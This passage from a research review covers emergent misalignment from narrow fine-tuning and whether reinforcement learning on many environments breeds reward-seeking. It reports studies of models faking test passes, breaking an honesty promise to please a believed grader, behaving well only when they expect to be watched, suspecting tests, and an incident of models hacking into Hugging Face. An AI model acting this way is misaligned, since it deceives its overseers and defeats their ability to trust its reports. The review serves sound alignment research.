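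The researchers then found that the broad solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of weight change. Stability is how little the loss rises when random noise perturbs that change.

Efficiency matters because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and tends to find solutions close to them. Suppose the narrow solution needs a weight change twice as large as the broad one to reach the same loss. The sum of its squared changes is then four times as large, so any pressure towards small changes favours the broad solution, much as weight decay favours the more efficient circuit in grokking.

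The comparison would be unfair if the penalty had produced an unusually poor narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for a better one by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with 29 learning schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-behaved model with a similar or lower training loss. However, changing only the schedule may not be enough to steer training towards a different kind of solution.

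Stability may accompany a general solution without being the reason that training finds it. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) describes networks trained on modular arithmetic with a method that seeks flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The networks reached very flat solutions but still only memorised the training data.

### What pretraining had already built

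The broad solution can be small because the model doesn't have to learn it from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that during pretraining a model learns to represent many kinds of character, or personas, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identifies a feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Activating it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In another experiment, rewarding reasoning models for wrong answers also made them broadly misaligned. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the models already represented most of the broad change.

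If the network has already learned the general method during pretraining, the fixed term g drops to zero, and so does the break-even threshold of g/(s − a) tasks. With the earlier illustrative values, a separate solution for the new task takes 500 bits, while reusing the general mechanism takes 20. Diverse tasks earlier in training can therefore cause later training on a single task to have broad effects.

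Nadaf tested whether such a mechanism exists before fine-tuning by running the same answers through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker. The main directions of this difference were similar across four subjects, including code, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

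Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the training topic, so it may have taken away the ability to represent any bad adviser, rather than just preventing narrow misbehaviour from becoming broad.

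The loss curved about seven times as sharply along weight directions that misaligned models had changed as along random ones, although one might expect directions that are easy to move along to be flat. This sharper curvature fits the earlier finding that the average loss rises most sharply along directions that many inputs use.

It is less certain that varied pretraining created these directions, because Nadaf's model had already been trained to follow instructions. But Drake and Eberstadt detected a similar direction in a model without instruction training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates features linked to misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

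An experiment by Anthropic researchers, cited in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), comes closer to a causal test. The researchers eliminated the broad change by training on pretraining-style documents that broke the association between cheating for rewards and bad behaviour. This shows that associations learned from text can determine how broadly narrow training changes a model. It does not show how much variety the text needs.

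Small models could help answer that question. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models pretrained on every combination of five artificial domains and six tasks, then fine-tuned for ten steps on bad examples from one combination. Varying the number of domains and tasks in pretraining, while holding the amount of data fixed, would test whether more diverse pretraining makes the change from fine-tuning broader.

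### Inferring the author

Another explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about who wrote it. Secretly inserting security flaws suggests that an author is untrustworthy in other ways, but writing flawed code for a class does not, which would explain why the educational version had so little effect. This explanation is also compatible with reuse. Predicting varied text requires a model to keep track of different kinds of author, and fine-tuning could then select one of them.

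Nadaf's comparison of the two versions only weakly supports this account. The first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code with an educational explanation, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. After 375 steps, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the ordinary version.

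If models infer an author's character from the fine-tuning data, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence of bad character than the same amount on one. Nadaf kept the total amount of data fixed and spread it over four subjects. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of prepared answers, showed a small extra effect. More varied fine-tuning data may therefore help the change spread, but variety is clearly not necessary.

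Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour too widely when nothing in the training data suggests a malicious author. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, but models carried the behaviour over to contexts where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

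Fine-tuning may cause broad misalignment merely by wearing away safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes, but losing refusals can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests also became broadly misaligned. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, instruction-trained models moved back towards their pretrained state by similar amounts whether they learned secure or insecure code, but only some of them became broadly misaligned.

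### One persona or several directions

Comparisons between datasets complicate the persona account. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models instructed to act evil did not consistently show this pattern.

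Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, also reduced misalignment by about half on average. For some of the advice datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which may account for part of the correlation. But this did not apply to insecure code.

Li and colleagues also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in the fine-tuned models. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

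This seems to conflict with the strong overlap Nadaf found between subjects. The difference may be because Nadaf compared identical answers in an unmodified model, whereas Li and colleagues used the models' own answers after fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that a direction found by subtracting average activations may also reflect the content and style of the answers. Pretraining may have built several related directions, with each dataset strengthening a different combination. Even a common direction would not prove that the models share a circuit.

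### When the change stays narrow

Broad changes are not always the easiest solution. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, which restricts the weight change to a small number of directions, and using full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely. Both methods taught the instruction-trained model to write insecure code, but it gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

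They suggest that LoRA lacks the capacity to build a separate circuit for insecure code and therefore reuses the persona. Raising the rank from 1 to 64 reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 10.4% to 1.3%. Similarly, the digit-recognition network reused few weights for new tasks until almost none were free. However, higher-rank models also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. Smaller Qwen models showed no such decline.

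To test whether the persona was a shortcut, Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training loss changed as they moved activations towards the persona. At the start of fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, compared with near zero when they moved activations in a random direction. The slope towards the persona was also −0.37 on secure code, so much of the benefit was not specific to security flaws. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was nearly zero, presumably because a dedicated circuit had made the persona unnecessary.

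Full fine-tuning did produce broad misalignment when the data contained openly harmful advice:

| Training data | Rating for how openly harmful the data is | Size of the loss slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

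The loss slope ranked the four datasets correctly, but the harmfulness rating did not. This suggests that the breadth of a change depends on whether an existing mechanism still helps with the new task after the model has learned that task. With only four datasets and one training run for each model, this is still a hypothesis to test.

Adding harmless examples can also narrow the change. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had limited the misbehaviour to contexts involving fish, but within those contexts it still extended beyond recipes.

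The same happened when insecure code was mixed with ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% when it was also instructed to format answers as Python text. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. A control that appears to keep a change narrow may therefore only make it depend on a cue that the standard questions lack.

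## Reinforcement learning on varied environments: does it favour reward-seeking?

Fine-tuning shows a model which answers to give, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to find good answers itself. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the best-scoring ones more likely. Developers train language models this way in many environments, each with its own kind of task and its own grader, which is usually automated. Fixing code and solving maths problems may need different skills, but in both cases a grader scores the result. A model trained in enough environments might therefore learn to work out what the grader will score highly.

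Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-hacking is different: it means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

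| | Reward-hacking | No reward-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A model works out that faking a pass on its code's tests will score well, and does so | A model considers faking a pass, but expects a grader to notice and solves the task |
| No reward-seeking | A boat in a racing game spins in circles because this earned points in training | A model solves the task without thinking about its score |

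A reward-seeker that doesn't hack behaves well only because it expects a grader to notice bad behaviour. It may behave differently when it believes nothing is grading it or the grader is easy to fool. A model can therefore apply reward-seeking across many tasks without having learned a general solution to the tasks its designers had in mind.

### A habit that every environment reinforces

If thinking about the grader increases reward in every environment, then every environment reinforces it, while a skill that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. This resembles how simple multi-task networks learn shared features faster than task-specific ones. The 2019 prediction that varied situations favour search relies on a similar comparison.

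*Physics of RL*, an online post from early 2026, turns the idea into a toy model. In each environment, a language model thinks about reward with probability p. Its average score is r when it does and h when it relies on local skill, meaning heuristics for that environment. Its expected reward is

p·r + (1 − p)·h.

The difference r − h is the skill gap. The toy model also includes the learnability of each skill (how fast it improves with use) and transfer (how far a change in one environment carries over to others). A language model that rarely thinks about reward gets little practice at it.

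In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it scores better from the start and local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to overtake local skill.

### The critical number of environments

A simplified calculation shows how the number of environments can decide the outcome. Let z = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log odds of reward-seeking. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes z at the rate

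dz/dt = p(1 − p)(r − h).

When p is small, so is p(1 − p), because training can't do much to reinforce a strategy that the language model hardly ever tries. The equation then implies that 1/p falls at a rate of r − h. With N similar environments, the rate is K times as high, where

K = 1 + (N − 1)·c

and c is the fraction of each environment's reinforcement that carries over to another.

Suppose that reward-seeking initially raises the average score by 0.4, but that local skill improves and closes the gap exponentially, with a time constant of 50. Over the whole of training, the gap then adds up to 0.4 × 50 = 20. Reward-seeking becomes common only if 20·K is larger than the initial value of 1/p. If c = 0.5, the requirements are:

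| Initial chance of reward-seeking | K needed | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | About 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | About 10,000 |

With only ten environments and an initial chance of 1 in 1,000, training would raise the chance to 1 in 890 before the gap closed. The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Critical diversity plotted against the initial chance on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line, as do the values in this table.

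The calculation assumes that local skills don't transfer. If they transferred as well as reward-seeking does, the gap would close K times as fast and extra environments would make no difference. *Physics of RL* also describes simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments, where transfer between two environments depended on their similarity. More environments again led to more reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. Equal transfer may have been enough here because reward-seeking learned in environments where it helps a lot can transfer to those where it helps little.

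The toy model makes several other assumptions that the post describes as possibly unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that both strategies can eventually earn the full reward, and that the effects of different environments add up. It also assumes that learning to do a task directly doesn't help the language model do it while thinking about the grader. In practice, a model that thinks about its grader still has to write working code, and the post suggests that allowing for this overlap in skills would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

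The skill gap is probably the most important assumption. Thinking about the grader can raise the score when the instructions are vague or omit something the grader checks, but it may only waste time when the instructions cover everything the grader checks.

### Arithmetic generalises too

One commenter on the post considered defining reward-seeking as whatever works across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic probably generalises well too and isn't reward-seeking. The toy model's equations would also apply if p were the probability of calculating carefully. The model therefore predicts that variety favours habits that transfer well. Which habit spreads most depends on how much each one raises the score and how often the language model tries it before training, so it need not be reward-seeking.

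The same commenter wanted the toy model to include how much training it takes to learn each skill. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills don't, it provides the same performance with less to learn, so training should converge on it however rare it is at first. But if it only works in combination with the local skill for each environment, the model has to learn it in addition to those skills. The general method then doesn't reduce the amount of learning needed, however many environments there are, as with random tasks in the break-even calculation.

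Another commenter doubted that reward-seeking is always the easier skill to improve. Explicit reasoning about reward might lead a model to try better strategies, but a drive specific to one context might make the best strategy there easier to notice and learn. A third suggested that reward-seeking develops when graders judge only the result, and that rewarding answers for staying on the task might prevent it. Graders would then have to recognise when a model is reasoning about them, which is difficult if the model doesn't write this reasoning down.

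### Equations for real training

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answers. The probability of an answer changes in proportion to that probability times an average over the training prompts. Each answer the model might give to those prompts contributes to the average according to its probability, how far its score is above or below the expected score, and how much an update on it carries over to the first answer.

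The equation implies that training can discourage a strategy even where it works. Suppose that a shortcut scores 1 point above average in one environment and 0.3 below average in each of nine others, that the model uses it equally often in all ten, and that half of each update carries over. In the environment where the shortcut works, the net pressure on it is

1 − 9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.35.

Varied training can therefore remove local strategies as well as reinforce general ones. But if the model learned to use the shortcut only in the environment where it works, the negative terms would disappear.

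Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it empirically across several models and training methods. It is meant to help developers identify and address the pressures that make misaligned traits more common.

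A general habit should also gain an advantage over local skills when the same total amount of training is spread across more environments. If 100,000 attempts are divided equally among ten environments, each local skill is practised in 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it is practised in only 100. A habit that transfers perfectly benefits from all 100,000 attempts in both cases. But as with the toy model, this argument applies as much to arithmetic or checking one's work as to reward-seeking.

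The model's starting point may matter as much as the number of environments. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a reward function can evaluate only the motivations that a model explores. In the table above, making reward-seeking ten times as common before reinforcement learning has about the same effect as training on ten times as many environments. Pretraining could produce such a difference in starting point, much as the personas it creates seem to influence how far bad behaviour spreads in fine-tuning.

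### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A reward-seeker and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, on invented documents written like ordinary pretraining text. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

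The researchers could have stated these preferences in the prompt instead, but a model might not have believed the prompt or might have recognised that it was being tested. In one transcript, a model chose what the users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

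| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

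When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's tendency to favour one of them changed comparatively little during training. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at acting on what they had read, because such a general improvement should have affected these cases too.

In another test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack was more sensitive to its grader's preferences than the original. Its behaviour shifted towards those preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Reward-hacking is different from reward-seeking, but training a model to reward-hack can evidently increase its reward-seeking.

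Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. They also doubt that adding more varied environments would remove it. Variety can remove some shortcuts. If the coin in the video game described earlier had been in random places during training, an agent that ran to the end of the level would often have missed it and earned no reward. But a model that correctly works out what every grader wants earns a high reward in all environments, so adding more of them would not penalise reward-seeking.

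These results describe behaviour. They don't identify a circuit or show that the o3 checkpoints were reward-seeking on all inputs. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular kinds of input, because a model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Several separate habits, each limited to one kind of input, could look like one general habit if the tests are similar.

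### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR.

The Olmo result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't lead every model to pursue reward in general. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 experiment, however, considers today's models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and cites an incident in which models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so Meinke attributes it to the models' general pursuit of reward.

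The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. One compared two points in one company's reinforcement learning run, and the other compared a different model before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 also learns from example answers and then from preferences between answers before RLVR begins, which may affect how often it thinks about graders at the start. The experiments probably also used different environments and amounts of reinforcement learning.

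A related trait did grow with further training in the same family of models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions trained on the same data, one with about three more weeks of RLVR. The version with more training mentioned that it might be in a test roughly twice as often. Suspecting a test isn't the same as trying to please a grader, but the comparison shows that such traits can grow without any increase in variety. The trend in o3 could likewise come from the amount of training.

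Neither the o3 experiment nor the replication varied the number of environments while keeping everything else the same. *Physics of RL* proposes doing this with small language models. Researchers would build environments in which reasoning about reward raises the score, and fine-tune a model to reason this way occasionally. They would then train copies on one environment or on several and measure when the habit takes over. If the toy model is right, training on more environments should let the habit take over even if it starts out rarer. Measuring how well arithmetic and other harmless habits spread in the same runs would show whether reward-seeking has any special advantage.

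### Good conduct can spread too

Training can also reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to realistic conversations designed to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all of it on standard data.

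The model trained on good conduct did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. It also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later fine-tuned it on unsafe medical answers.

This effect spread even without variety in the conversations. When they were only about health, the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward-hacking in code. As with narrow fine-tuning on bad advice, training may have strengthened a trait the model could already express in many contexts. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not report a comparison that isolates the effect of the number of domains.

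The improvement doesn't show what the model learned. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker could also do well on alignment tests by working out that their graders favour honesty. The model's resistance to later harmful training is some evidence of a more lasting change, although Jagadeesh and colleagues have not isolated the cause. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader, as in the o3 experiment, would test more directly what it learned.

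The size of the effect also depends on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with two others. They suspect that their artificial training conversations weren't good enough to improve the other models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

### Switching between specialists

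A model trained on varied environments could learn a specialised strategy for each one and switch between them instead of learning a single general strategy, especially if it trains on the environments in turn and not mixed together. The outcome probably depends partly on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure it is under to share circuits.

Suppose one grader rewards short answers and another rewards long ones. If the prompts show which grader applies, the model can learn both styles and choose between them. If they don't, and training alternates between long blocks with each grader, the model may keep replacing one style with the other. Switching graders more often leaves less time to specialise within each block, so training more strongly favours circuits that work for both. If the environments are thoroughly mixed and the model can't tell them apart,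 its best option may be a compromise, such as answers of medium length.

Reward-seeking could itself be a way of switching between specialised ways of answering. The model would use one shared step, working out what the current grader rewards, to select among them. The networks trained on cognitive tasks similarly combined shared and specialised parts. More varied environments might then strengthen the shared step while leaving most of the ways of answering as specialised as before.
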